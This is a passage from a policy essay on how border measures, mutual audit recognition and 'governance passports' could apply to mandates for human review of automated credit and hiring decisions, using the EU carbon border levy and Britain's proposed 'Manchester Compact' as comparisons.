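These disputes concern taxes and competition between platforms, not human review. But a border measure would also impose costs on American companies, such as those that sell hiring tools and credit models in Europe. A trade specialist quoted by 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, points out that Section 301 tariffs often hit exporters unconnected to the original dispute. If tariffs hit French winemakers, for example, they might lobby their government against a rule on loan applications.

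Retaliation could cost far more than the mandate is worth. In the previous section's example, a mandate gave 180,000 people a real review. If retaliation cost exporters €100 million, each review would have to be worth more than €550 on average to justify that loss. A government might reasonably refuse to let another country's threats decide its laws, but it should expect its exporters to do this calculation.

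### Clubs, passports and the Manchester Compact

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, which border measures sharpen. These measures reduce the gain from moving a decision abroad but also make a provider follow the separate rules of every country it sells to.

Suppose a firm sells decisions in ten countries, each requiring its own €20,000 annual audit. The firm pays €200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with a €2 million turnover, like the small hiring firm in the Clearview section. If the countries recognised one another's audits, the firm would pay €20,000. That saving is a good reason to form the clubs of countries that Lancieri et al. think may emerge. They also see a pull towards isolationism, however, and warn that companies sometimes try to capture the rules.

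Research on carbon leakage supports larger clubs of countries. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, bringing another 10% of global emissions under a policy lowered leakage by nearly 5 percentage points. A club would therefore need to add about 16% of global emissions to reduce leakage as much as a border adjustment does.

The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* doubts that a single global AI regulator will emerge and proposes ways to make national systems work together. Governments would recognise one another's core safety standards and align their laws with technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. To gain market access, developers would have to keep "governance passports", which are auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models.

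Such passports could spare providers many duplicate audits. But they describe the model, and a well-tested credit model can still have a reviewer who approves everything it recommends. For oversight mandates, a passport would also need to record who reviewed the decisions, how long the reviews took, how often reviewers changed the result, and how well they did on test files.

Britain is trying to reach a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

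- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot use it.

Britain will seek international agreement on AI regulation during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

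The compact is mainly about advanced systems that might improve themselves without human direction. A lender could comply with all four guardrails and still reject 30,000 people without anyone reading their files. Britain itself loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025. Still, countries could use the first and third guardrails as a starting point for common standards on when a person can intervene and how an outsider checks it. G20 agreements usually have no legal force, so countries would have to make those standards duties under national law.

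### The charge of protectionism

Critics of border measures say rich countries use them to protect their industries. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to the carbon levy because the EU imposed it unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Many people also consider the levy unfair to developing countries because it restricts their options for building up industry.

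The models partly support this objection. Branger and Quirion found that border adjustment shifts part of the cost of climate policy to countries outside the policy. They also found that global economic welfare fell in the studies that reported it, though those studies did not count the benefit of lower emissions.

Defenders reply that European producers pay the carbon price too, so the levy removes an advantage that importers gained from weaker climate policy. It also rewards cleaner exporters. Neder expects steel and other prices in the EU to rise as free permits disappear, which would reduce the net cost to Chinese exporters from €1,385 million to €935 million. If they sent only their cleanest goods, they would make a net gain of €147 million.

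A similar reply could work for human review, but only if the rule counts reviews done abroad. The Indian contractor can review a file for €0.75 and a domestic rival for €3, so a fair mandate might bring the contractor more business. Requiring reviewers to work in the home country would remove that advantage without making the reviews better, and the charge of protectionism would be hard to answer.

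Governments may also have a legitimate reason to look closely at foreign software, because a credit model trained on borrowers in one country can misjudge borrowers in another. But a domestic model can be wrong too, so a regulator that wants to find mistakes should send the same test files to both.

The fixed cost of an audit is a more serious problem for small firms in poorer countries, which may have no approved auditor nearby. The carbon levy partly solves this by letting accredited verification firms delegate site visits in China to Chinese companies. Auditors of human review could also delegate visits to local companies, which would cost less than flying inspectors in from Europe and give the exporting country some of the work.
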